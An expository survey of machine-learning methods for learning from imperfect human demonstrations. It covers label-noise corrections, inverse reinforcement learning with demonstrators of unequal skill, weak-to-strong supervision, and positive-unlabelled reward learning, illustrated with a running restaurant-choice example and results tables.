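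When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly to weigh twenty explanations, it gave this one a probability of 1.2%. When they asked it only how likely each move would be under each explanation, then combined the answers with Bayes' theorem, the probability rose to 48.4%. The probability was 0.3% if the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway. In this case, the model's estimates of how goals lead to actions were useful, but it did badly when it had to reason from actions back to an explanation in a single step.

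LIRAS, a system by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), also uses a language model for only part of the task. The language model writes a formal description of a scene and of what the person in it might want or believe, and a separate program then infers the person's goals. The system's answers matched human judgements better than those of language models working alone. But the researchers fixed the Boltzmann model in advance as the rule for how the person chooses actions, so LIRAS allows for false beliefs but not for temptation.

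*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer what a person cared about, such as keeping away from a laptop, by comparing their demonstration with the shortest path. This helps when an instruction like "stay away" is vague. But the method treats detours as deliberate, so it could interpret a clumsy movement as a preference.

These systems need accurate estimates of how often people make mistakes, and language models have tended to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles, using a dataset of thousands of such choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with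 that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

An error in this direction could reverse the inference about the dinners. If a language model estimated that café-lovers give in on 10% of evenings instead of 70%, but got the rate for donut-lovers right, seven donut dinners out of ten would favour the hypothesis that the person prefers donuts by about 1,200 to 1.

Liu and colleagues also showed the models other people's choices and asked what those people preferred. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's answers to the same questions. People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. Agreement with human judges is therefore a poor test of whether a demonstrator model is accurate, although Ying and colleagues used it. Such agreement may still be useful for deciding what counts as a mistake, where human judgement is the only standard available, but data are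 needed to determine how often people make the mistake.

The models in that study date from 2024, but slightly newer ones showed a similar tendency. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lost by playing "too smart" in a guessing game where players do best by predicting how far ahead others will think. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

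One could also have a language model make the choices and treat its errors as a sample of human ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that this becomes less reliable for some errors as models improve. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, where people make well-known mistakes. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models make choices in 25 psychological tasks and compared them with networks trained on human choices. The models' similarity to humans depended on the task and on how the researchers set them up. Giving the models a memory of earlier rounds mainly made their choices more predictable rather than more human.

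We can trust a language model's estimates more after checking them against people whose goals we know. For example, we would reject an estimate that café-lovers give in on 10% of evenings if a group with known goals gave in on 70%. Horter and colleagues made a small correction of this kind to their bias judge, using far less data than it takes to train a network like SRI from scratch.

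## Demonstrations as noisy labels

A learner can allow for mistakes without knowing what causes them. In image classification, some labels are wrong, such as "cat" on a photo of a fox. We can likewise treat a recorded action as a possibly wrong label for the action the person intended. The learner then only needs to know how often each intended action leads to each recorded one.

### Three kinds of label noise

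*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of noise. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-dependent noise, that chance depends on the correct label. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the example, so a blurred photo is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. In a demonstration, the example is a situation, so "situation-dependent" is a clearer name.

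For the ten dinners, uniform noise might mean the person ends up at the wrong restaurant on 20% of evenings, regardless of where they meant to go. Under class-dependent noise, they might end up elsewhere on 60% of the evenings when they set out for the café, but on only 10% of the evenings when they set out for the donut shop. If the 60% error rate applies only on streets with a donut shop, the noise is situation-dependent. The Boltzmann model also implies situation-dependent noise, because mistakes are rarer under it when more is at stake.

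Class-dependent noise includes errors that go in only one direction. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out that this case is closely related to positive-unlabelled learning.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If we know the error rates, we can work backwards from the record. Take the class-dependent rates of 60% and 10%, and let q be the share of evenings on which the person sets out for the café. They eat donuts on 60% of those evenings and on 90% of the others, so

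0.6q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.7,

which gives q = 2/3. The person meant to eat at the café two evenings out of three, although the record shows mostly donuts. With a uniform error rate of 20%, the same record gives q = 1/6.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to build such a correction into training. Both use a table T that gives the probability of each recorded label for each correct one. For demonstrations, this table is a simple demonstrator model. The "forward" correction lets the policy π predict the intended action, uses T to convert this into a prediction of the recorded action, and compares that with the record:

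loss = −log Σ T(recorded action | intended action) × π(intended action | s),

where the sum covers every action the person might have intended. A policy that sets out for the café two evenings in three then predicts donuts on 70% of evenings, which matches the record.

The "backward" correction changes the loss itself. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives the formula for two options, which comes from earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. If both options have an error rate of ρ, it is

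corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) × loss against the recorded label − ρ × loss against the other label] / (1 − 2ρ).

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. At ρ = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.75 for a prediction that agrees with the record and 1.75 for one that contradicts it. A policy that always predicts the intended action agrees with the record 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A policy that is always wrong has an average corrected loss of 1. Both averages equal the losses the policies would have with perfect labels.

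With enough data, a flexible enough model and the right T, both corrections lead to the same policy as clean labels would. In experiments by Patrini and colleagues, mostly on images and text with artificially corrupted labels, the forward version worked better. The backward version can magnify chance variations in the data. At ρ = 0.45, for example, the two losses become −4.5 and 5.5.

If the person's most common action in each situation is the intended one, a cloned policy that always takes its most probable action will avoid the person's mistakes without any correction.

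*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) also relies on the majority being right. Its method treats the half of the data that looks least unusual as clean, trains a model on that half, and uses the model to repair the rest. This makes sense for occasional sensor glitches, but a similar filter applied to the dinners would keep the donut evenings and try to repair the café evenings.

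### Which side of one half?

Suppose the person wants the same restaurant every evening and ends up at the other one with probability ρ. Starting from even odds, seven donut dinners and three café dinners then give odds for donuts of

((1 − ρ)/ρ)^4.

At ρ = 0.3 the odds are about 30 to 1 for donuts, as in the earlier calculation with the Boltzmann model. At ρ = 0.5 the dinners provide no evidence, and at ρ = 0.6 the odds are about 5 to 1 for the café.

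We can't tell from the dinners whether ρ is above or below one half. A person who wants donuts and errs 30% of the time eats donuts on 70% of evenings, and so does a person who wants the café and errs 70% of the time. The anti-rational planner fits the data for the same reason. It acts against its goal, so pairing it with the opposite goal produces the same behaviour.

Most methods therefore assume that errors are not too common. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) requires error rates below one half. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that the two error rates add up to less than one in every situation. The rates of 60% and 10% satisfy this. If they added up to exactly one, the person would eat donuts equally often whichever restaurant they wanted. If they added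 up to more than one, a donut dinner would be evidence that the person wanted the café.

The corrections don't need this assumption if someone supplies the right rates. If ρ is known to be 0.6, for example, the backward formula gives a lower loss for contradicting the record than for agreeing with it, but it is difficult to find out the value of ρ.

### Estimating the error rate

The dinners give us one number, the 70% share of donuts, but we have three unknowns: how often the person sets out for the café and the two error rates. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that, in general, different combinations of true labels and error rates can produce the same noisy data. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) studies a case in which the learner also knows how common each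 correct label is. As its title indicates, even this knowledge is not enough in general.

The record does limit the error rates. Liu and Tao use the fact that if the two error rates add up to less than one, neither can exceed the frequency of the label it produces. The café accounts for 30% of all dinners, so the person ends up there on at most 30% of the evenings when they set out for the donut shop. Likewise, they end up at the donut shop on at most 70% of the evenings when they set out for the café. These limits still allow both of the simplest explanations, that the person always wants donuts and that they always want the café.

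Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates from "perfect examples", cases where the correct label is certain. Suppose the person has booked a table at the café for a friend's birthday. If they end up at the donut shop on 20% of such evenings, the error rate for the café is 20%. This assumes that the rate is the same on ordinary evenings, when nobody is waiting for them. The learner also has to know which examples are perfect. If it chooses the situations where the person behaves most consistently, it might choose a street where they always give in to temptation.

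Several labels for the same case can also help. Suppose some flatmates want the same dinner each evening but buy it separately, with the same two error rates and independent mistakes. With two flatmates, we can measure how often one of them eats donuts and how often both do, but there are three unknowns, the two error rates and how often the flatmates want donuts. A third flatmate adds the missing measurement, how often all three eat donuts. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof by Liu and colleagues that two noisy labels are too few in general and three are enough, except for determining which label is which.

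This exception again arises because the learner can't tell whether the error rate is above or below one half. With a uniform error rate ρ, two flatmates disagree on a fraction 2ρ(1 − ρ) of evenings. If they disagree on 42% of evenings, ρ could be 0.3 or 0.7, and adding flatmates would not show which. The errors must also be independent. If all three flatmates walk past the same donut shop and give in on the same evenings, they will mostly agree, and the learner will estimate a low error rate even if they often give in.

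### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When people differ in how often they err, a learner can use the differences between them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this in a method called IRLEED. It assumes that everyone should be pursuing the same reward r, but that demonstrator i actually pursues r + ε_i, where ε_i is a personal bias. Each person also has their own rationality parameter β_i. The probability of an action is

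P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i × Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i is the "soft" value of the action under the reward that person i pursues.

The learner searches for the shared reward r, the biases ε_i and the values of β that together make everyone's demonstrations most probable. It adjusts each person's ε_i until the model predicts that person's behaviour. It fits r to everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to people with a high β. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data, by contrast, can only match the average demonstrator.

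The true reward is only one of many equally good fits. For example, if we add 1 to the shared value of donuts and subtract 1 from everyone's personal bias towards donuts, no prediction changes. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that their method will find the true reward. In the extreme case, the shared reward could be zero and the personal biases could explain everything. The practical version of their method prevents this by penalising large biases.

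The penalty makes the method attribute whatever people's behaviour has in common to their goal. Suppose three diners all prefer the café by 1, and temptation adds 1.5, 2 and 2.5 to the appeal of donuts. They behave as if they preferred donuts by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The squared biases are smallest if donuts are actually better by 1 and the diners misjudge this by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the method infers that. It corrects the differences between the diners but counts their average temptation as part of the goal.

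Beliaev and Pedarsani avoid this problem in their grid experiments by drawing each simulated person's biases at random around zero. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. In a spacecraft-landing game with noisy and biased simulated players, IRLEED scored 28% above the best player, while a standard IRL method scored 32% below that player.

IRLEED was also tested on recordings of skilled human players of two Atari games, combined with data from a trained program. It scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 768 and 8,049 without the human data. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colours and timing, so the method may have been partly correcting for this mismatch rather than for human error.

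### Using identity as a label

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, take a different approach in a method called LEOS-IL. They assume that all demonstrators draw their actions from the same two pools, one of good behaviour and one of bad. Demonstrator i draws from the good pool with probability α_i, which measures their skill:

P_i(s, a) = α_i × P_good(s, a) + (1 − α_i) × P_bad(s, a).

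Nobody has labelled the actions as good or bad, but the record shows who took each one. Suppose Ann has a skill of 0.9, Ben has a skill of 0.1, and both recorded equally many actions. If an action occurs only in the good pool, there is a 90% chance that it came from Ann. If it occurs only in the bad pool, there is a 10% chance. LEOS-IL can therefore train a classifier to guess who took an action and convert the guess into a score for how good the action is. If the classifier gives Ann a probability of c, the score is

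(c − 0.1) / 0.8,

which is 1 for an action found only in the good pool and 0 for one found only in the bad pool.

The conversion depends on the skill levels, which the learner doesn't know, so it estimates skills and scores in turn:

1. Guess a skill between 0.1 and 0.9 for each demonstrator at random.
2. Train the classifier, using the current skill estimates to convert between identities and scores.
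3. Set each person's skill to the share of their actions that score above one half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If everyone ends up with nearly the same skill, start again with new guesses.

The learner can still swap the good and bad labels. The demonstrations would look exactly the same if Ann's skill were 0.1, Ben's were 0.9 and the two pools swapped names. LEOS-IL therefore uses an expert's answers about five actions, and reverses all its labels if most of the answers contradict them. A single answer worked about as well in the tests, because the classifier had usually separated the pools well and the only thing left to determine was which pool was good. If Ann eats donuts on 90% of evenings and Ben on 10%, one reliable answer about what they both want can show whether donuts are the good choice, which observing more dinners can't.

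LEOS-IL then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards and refining them during training. Pan and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. The good actions came from a fully trained controller and the bad ones from an early version of it. Six simulated demonstrators with different skills contributed 5,000 actions each.

The table shows the average reward late in training. "Best rival" is the best of five other methods that used all the data, and "good data only" is adversarial imitation trained on just the good actions.

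| Robot | Skill range | Best rival | LEOS-IL | Good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
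| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

When the demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL classified more than 99.9% of actions correctly before it began training the policy. Demonstrators with skills from 0.05 to 0.15 behaved so similarly that their identity was a poor indicator of quality, and only 43% to 79% of the actions classified as good were actually good. Refining the scores during policy training raised this share to at least 88%.

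In each round of refinement, LEOS-IL treats a fixed share of the highest-scoring actions as good. Pan and colleagues set this to the true share of good actions, which a real user might not know. For Ant in the low-skill test, the true share was 10%. When they set it to 20% instead, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

Pan and colleagues compared LEOS-IL with ILEED, an older relative of IRLEED that treats mistakes as random, but not with IRLEED itself. IRLEED allows each person to make different kinds of mistakes, whereas LEOS-IL assumes that everyone's mistakes come from the same pool. But LEOS-IL can find good behaviour even when it is rare and the bad behaviour is consistent. Neither method can recognise a mistake that everyone makes equally often. In LEOS-IL, the classifier cannot use such a mistake to tell who made it, so it gives Ann a probability of 0.5 and the action a middling score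 of 0.5.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

Sometimes every available supervisor is worse at a task than the learner could become, as when people train AI systems on tasks they can't do well themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones, an approach called weak-to-strong generalization. The strong students could outperform their weak teachers but did worse than students trained on correct labels, as Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi recount in *Trust Functions* (2026).

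A student can beat its teacher if it can't reproduce all of the teacher's errors. Suppose a critic rates restaurants, and a student learns to predict the ratings from price and cuisine. The critic gives one star too many on rainy days and one too few on dry days, which are equally common. The critic also gives expensive restaurants half a star too many and cheap ones half a star too few. The average squared error in the ratings is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The student doesn't know the weather, so the errors due to weather cancel out, but it learns the bias towards expensive restaurants. If the correct rating depends only on price and cuisine, the student's squared error is 0.25.

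Both of the critic's errors are systematic, yet the student inherits only one of them. A more capable student that also knew the weather would inherit both. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students that fit a weighted sum of fixed features to the labels:

student's error = unavoidable error + the part of the supervisor's error that the features can express.

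The unavoidable error is the error the student would have even with correct labels, so the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the student will do. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

### Errors that supervisors share

When several supervisors label the same data, one natural approach is to trust the labels they agree on. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for steps of reasoning about biology. Language-model judges label each step as correct or incorrect, and other models try to reach the known answer from that step. The method tests a label's reliability by checking whether these sources agree on that step and whether they agree on similar steps. The theoretical analysis assumes that this measure of reliability equals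 the probability that the label is correct. This assumption would fail if the judges shared a mistaken belief about a gene, because they would agree on the wrong label for every step that relied on that belief.

Li and Cai prove that disagreement between supervisors cannot reveal an error they share. If we add an amount to the true answer and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the labels stay the same. They also show two worlds that look identical without correct labels, but where the right decision about whom to trust in one is the reverse of the right decision in the other.

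In both worlds, each case comes with three independent coin flips, u, z and v, recorded as +1 or −1. Two supervisors give the labels

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v,

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v.

The correct answer is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The student can use u and z but not v, so from supervisor 1 it learns 2u + z and from supervisor 2 it learns −2u + z. The labels and both trained students are the same in the two worlds, but the average squared errors are very different:

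| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels gives a student that is worse than supervisor 1 in world A and better in world B. The best way to combine the supervisors also differs between the worlds. Even unlimited unlabelled cases would not help tell the worlds apart, because every case looks the same in both. Without correct labels, any method of choosing the weights has an expected loss of at least 0.25 relative to the best weights in one of the worlds, and equal weights achieve this minimum.

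Both supervisors also include z in their labels, though it is unrelated to the correct answer in either world. Their labels differ by 4u + 2v, so z doesn't show up in their disagreement. Any weighted average of the labels still contains z, which adds 1 to the student's error even with the best weights.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. In this example, if the correct labels had random noise with a variance of 1, Li and Cai's bound would give an expected loss of at most about 0.033 after 100 labels. The number of labels needed grows with the number of supervisors, not with the number of features the student uses. These results cover students with fixed features and squared error, so they don't directly cover a language model whose features change during training. All the experiments used synthetic data.

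### Learning when to trust a teacher

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, the trust function, to predict from a weak teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers. The teacher then answers new questions, and the strong student trains only on the answers that the trust function rates highest.

For general knowledge and mathematics, the known answers came from different question sets than the student's training questions. For chess puzzles, they came from other puzzles in the same collection. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the smallest teacher and the largest student it taught in each model family. The last three columns use the same number of training examples.

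| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (OLMo2) | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge (Qwen3) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics (Qwen3) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess (OLMo2) | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess (Qwen3) | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

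The largest benefit was for OLMo2 on general knowledge, where random weak labels gave 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and trusted weak labels gave 96%. In mathematics, random weak labels already gave 84%, so there was less to gain. In chess, the OLMo2 student remained far behind one trained on correct labels.

The Qwen3 student did better at chess with trusted moves than with correct labels, mostly because of which puzzles were chosen. About 95% of the trusted moves matched the answer key. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the rest with the key's moves, the score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% for randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels. The trust function tended to choose easier puzzles, but choosing random puzzles of similar difficulty did not help the largest student.

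Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student as the teacher for the next larger one. The first teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and after several rounds the largest Qwen3 model solved 48.2%.

These results are strong for errors that a set of known answers can expose. If the known answers contained the teacher's own mistake, the trust function would learn to treat that mistake as reliable, and passing the mistake from student to student would preserve it. Trust functions also worked poorly when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Applying the idea to human demonstrators would require a substitute for the teacher's internal activations, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

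## Demonstrations as good examples among unlabelled behaviour

A trust function can sort a teacher's answers because someone has supplied questions with known answers. Often, though, a learner has only a few examples that someone vouches for and a lot of behaviour that nobody has judged. In adversarial imitation, the unjudged behaviour is the learner's own, and the classifier treats all of it as bad. This is roughly correct while the learner is incompetent, but when a robot begins to stack blocks successfully, its successes still count as bad. The classifier can then distinguish them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details such as lighting, and the robot loses reward for doing the task.

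Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, propose treating the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. The classifier then has to learn from this mixture and a set of known good examples, which is called positive-unlabelled learning. The same problem arises outside robotics. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with. If a disease is missing from the record, the patient may not have it, or no doctor may have looked for it.

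### Replacing the missing bad examples

Let η be the share of good behaviour in the pile. If we had examples of both kinds, we would train the classifier to minimise

η × loss on good examples + (1 − η) × loss on bad examples.

The demonstrations give us the first term, but we have no bad examples for the second. We can still work it out. Suppose we treat the whole pile as bad and measure the classifier's average loss. A share η of the pile is good and the rest is bad, so

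loss on the pile = η × loss on good examples treated as bad + (1 − η) × loss on bad examples.

If the demonstrations are typical of the good behaviour in the pile, we can measure the middle term on them. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) × loss on bad examples = loss on the pile − η × loss on demonstrations treated as bad.

For example, suppose η = 0.4 and, when we treat every example as bad, the average loss is 0.8 on the pile and 1.4 on the demonstrations. The bad examples contribute 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.24 to the pile's loss. Dividing by 0.6 gives their average loss, 0.4, without our having to identify any of them.

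If we wrongly set η to 0.6, the term becomes 0.8 − 0.84 = −0.04, which is impossible because a loss can't be negative. With exact averages, any η above 0.57 would give a negative result here. But a wrong value of 0.5 gives 0.10, which is a possible loss, so we can't detect the mistake from the result.

The term can also become negative when η is right. A flexible network can memorise a small set of demonstrations and become 99.9% sure that each of them is good. The loss for treating them as bad then rises from 1.4 to about 6.9, while the loss on the pile hardly changes, because the network hasn't memorised the good examples there. With η = 0.4, the term falls to about −2, which lowers the training loss even though the network has learned nothing about bad behaviour.

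Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, prevent this by replacing the term with

max(0, loss on the pile − η × loss on demonstrations treated as bad).

In practice, when the term falls too low on a batch of training data, their algorithm takes a step that raises it. They tested this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 100 labelled examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The network eventually got worse on new digits without the correction, but not with it. Newer methods, such as the one in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), still build on this correction. The correction removes impossible values, but someone still has to supply η.

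### Which good behaviour gets demonstrated?

The subtraction works only if the demonstrations resemble the good behaviour among the unlabelled examples. Bekker and Davis call the usual assumption "selected completely at random", meaning that every good example had the same chance of being labelled. A weaker assumption lets this chance depend on the example, but then the learner has to know how it does so or make further assumptions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled examples may have been easier to obtain or more obviously good. People who demonstrate a task may likewise choose the easiest way of doing it.

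This matters for a learner that succeeds in its own way. Suppose people always lift a mug by the handle, and a robot lifts it successfully every time, half the time by the handle and half by the rim. With unlimited data, the best classifier under the positive-unlabelled loss gives each kind of behaviour the score

η × frequency in the demonstrations / frequency in the pile,

up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.5, lifting by the handle scores 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1 and lifting by the rim scores 0. An ordinary adversarial classifier would give them 0.67 and 0. The new loss stops penalising the robot for succeeding as people do, but it still counts the other grip as a failure.

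A real network might score both grips highly if it generalises from the height of the mug and ignores the hand. Xu and Denil acknowledge that their objective encourages the classifier to label some share of the unlabelled examples as good, but does not determine which ones.

The formula also shows that η mostly rescales the scores. Apart from the cap at 1, it doesn't change which of two behaviours scores higher, and an ordinary adversarial classifier with unlimited data would rank them in the same order. The main practical benefit is therefore probably that the network relies less on irrelevant details.

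### Results with robots

Xu and Denil tested their method, PURL, on three simulated tasks: walking, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The demonstrations came from trained policies, with 50 runs each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and the classifier's only input was camera images. On walking, every method performed nearly as well as the demonstrator. On lifting, ordinary adversarial imitation failed to learn. A stronger version, which distorted the images to make memorising harder, learned, but more slowly than PURL, which performed nearly as well as the demonstrator. On stacking, PURL did much better than the stronger version but fell short of the demonstrator.

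The classifiers' behaviour fits this argument. During training on the lifting task, the adversarial classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones. PURL's classifier accepted nearly all of both. It worked best with η = 0.5. With lower values it classified everything as a failure, and with higher values as a success. Xu and Denil chose this value by trial and kept it fixed, although they note that η should rise as the robot improves.

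They also used the method to find out where a learned reward is reliable. The "good" examples were situations with known rewards, and the robot received no reward in situations the classifier rated as unlikely to resemble them. Without this check, one robot arm dropped the object and still received a high predicted reward, because the gripper was out of the camera's view.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to stored recordings, so that the robot needn't practise during training. Its method, ORIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled recordings, uses it to score all the data, and trains a policy that copies only the actions estimated to be better than its own. The method was tested on four robot-arm tasks. Each task had 8,000 recordings, of which between 161 and 298 served as demonstrations.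 ORIL's returns were 20% to 100% higher than those of behaviour cloning. The table shows two of the tasks.

| Training method | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, whole pile treated as bad | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

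On nine further control tasks, ORIL beat both kinds of cloning on five, roughly tied on three and lost on one. It was also less affected by poor data. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the number of recordings for a walking task by adding only bad ones, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score for cloning all the recordings fell from 396 to 248.

In their experiments, Żołna and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random from the successful recordings, so the assumption about selection held by design. They set η to 0.5 even though only about a quarter of the arm recordings were successful. The good results suggest that a rough value can be enough, perhaps because η has little effect on the ranking. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also reports little sensitivity to η. Its method uses η only to find recordings that are almost certainly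 bad, then trains a second classifier with those as the bad examples.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025) use the same loss for a different purpose in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*. They train robots to reach many different goals, and want them to practise on goals that are reachable from where they are. The good examples are goals that the robot reached later in the same recording, and the pile consists of goals picked at random from all the recordings. On a task of turning a block in a robot hand, this raised one learning method's score from 32.8 to 49.4. With 10% expert data instead of 50%, the gain on that task disappeared, but the gain on a pushing task was large. Yang and Pajarinen also set η to 0.5, and they accept some unreachable goals to avoid missing reachable ones.

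When someone can check the outcome of every run, nobody needs to guess η. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot on its own attempts at a task, each recorded as a success or a failure.

### Reports that leave things out

Positive-unlabelled learning can correct for people failing to do or mention something that would have been right. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in models that write radiology reports. A model fine-tuned on doctors' reports learns to leave out what the doctors left out. When two radiologists re-examined a set of X-rays, at least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 images, and the original reports for 14 of these didn't mention it. The doctors may well have noticed it, but someone checking the position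 of a tube in an intensive-care patient may not bother to report a slightly enlarged heart.

Kobayashi and colleagues have a language model edit each draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary preference training would favour the version without the finding whenever the doctor's report doesn't mention it. Their method treats the omission as missing information and applies the identity above, with η as the share of X-rays that really show the finding. When they randomly deleted up to 30% of the mentions of known findings, the corrected model still detected about 76% of the findings, while the uncorrected model missed more as deletions increased.

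On 500 real X-rays labelled by five radiologists, the correction also helped the models report findings that the original reports had omitted, except for enlarged hearts. The sample was too small to be sure how large the benefit was. A statistical test showed that the cases doctors mentioned looked different from those they omitted, so doctors were not choosing at random which ones to mention.

Suppose doctors report 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the two are equally common, so they report half of all cases. If they chose which cases to report at random, we could divide the probability that a doctor mentions the finding by 0.5 to get the probability that it is present. But because they favour severe cases, this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for an unmistakable mild case, when the answer should be 1, and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a severe case, which is impossible.

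Kobayashi and colleagues reduce this problem by using separate values of η for findings of different sizes and locations. They also found that setting η too low is safer than setting it too high, because a low value corrects fewer omissions but a high one can make the model report findings that aren't there.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies this approach to language models. It takes judgements about which of two answers is better, uses the human-verified ones as the good examples and leaves the rest unlabelled. People verify only a small, concentrated part of the data, so the assumption that the good examples are selected at random is doubtful here too.

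### When the demonstrations contain the mistakes

The radiology method assumes that doctors never report a finding that isn't there. The equivalent assumption, that every demonstration is good, fails when someone gives in to temptation, because some of their demonstrations are mistakes. In the ten-dinner example, the donut evenings and the café evenings would all count as good.

The classifier even pushes a learner away from the right answer after it has found it. Suppose the person wants the café, and the learner orders from there every night. With η = 0.5, the café's score is 0.5 × 0.3/1 = 0.15. If the learner then orders donuts one night in ten, donuts score the maximum of 1, because they are much rarer in its behaviour than in the person's. The scores are equal only when the learner orders donuts 70% of the time, so it ends up with the same mixture as a clone.

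Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, swap the roles. Their method, UID-GAIL, treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled pile and the learner's own behaviour as the known class. It assumes that a share α of the demonstrations resembles what the learner currently does, and it trains the learner to imitate the remainder. The identity has the same form as before:

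(1 − α) × loss on the remainder = loss on all demonstrations − α × loss on the learner's behaviour,

where all three losses treat the behaviour as good. An untrained learner behaves badly, so removing the demonstrations that resemble it should leave mostly good ones.

In the dinner example, the result depends on how the learner starts. Suppose α = 0.5 and the learner begins by ordering donuts every night. Removing five donut dinners from the record leaves two donut dinners and three café dinners, so the learner moves towards the café. If it begins by choosing at random, removing two and a half dinners of each kind leaves four and a half donut dinners and half a café dinner, so it moves towards donuts. The method needs a learner whose initial mistakes resemble the demonstrator's. That is plausible for clumsy movements, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to favour donuts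 as a person might.

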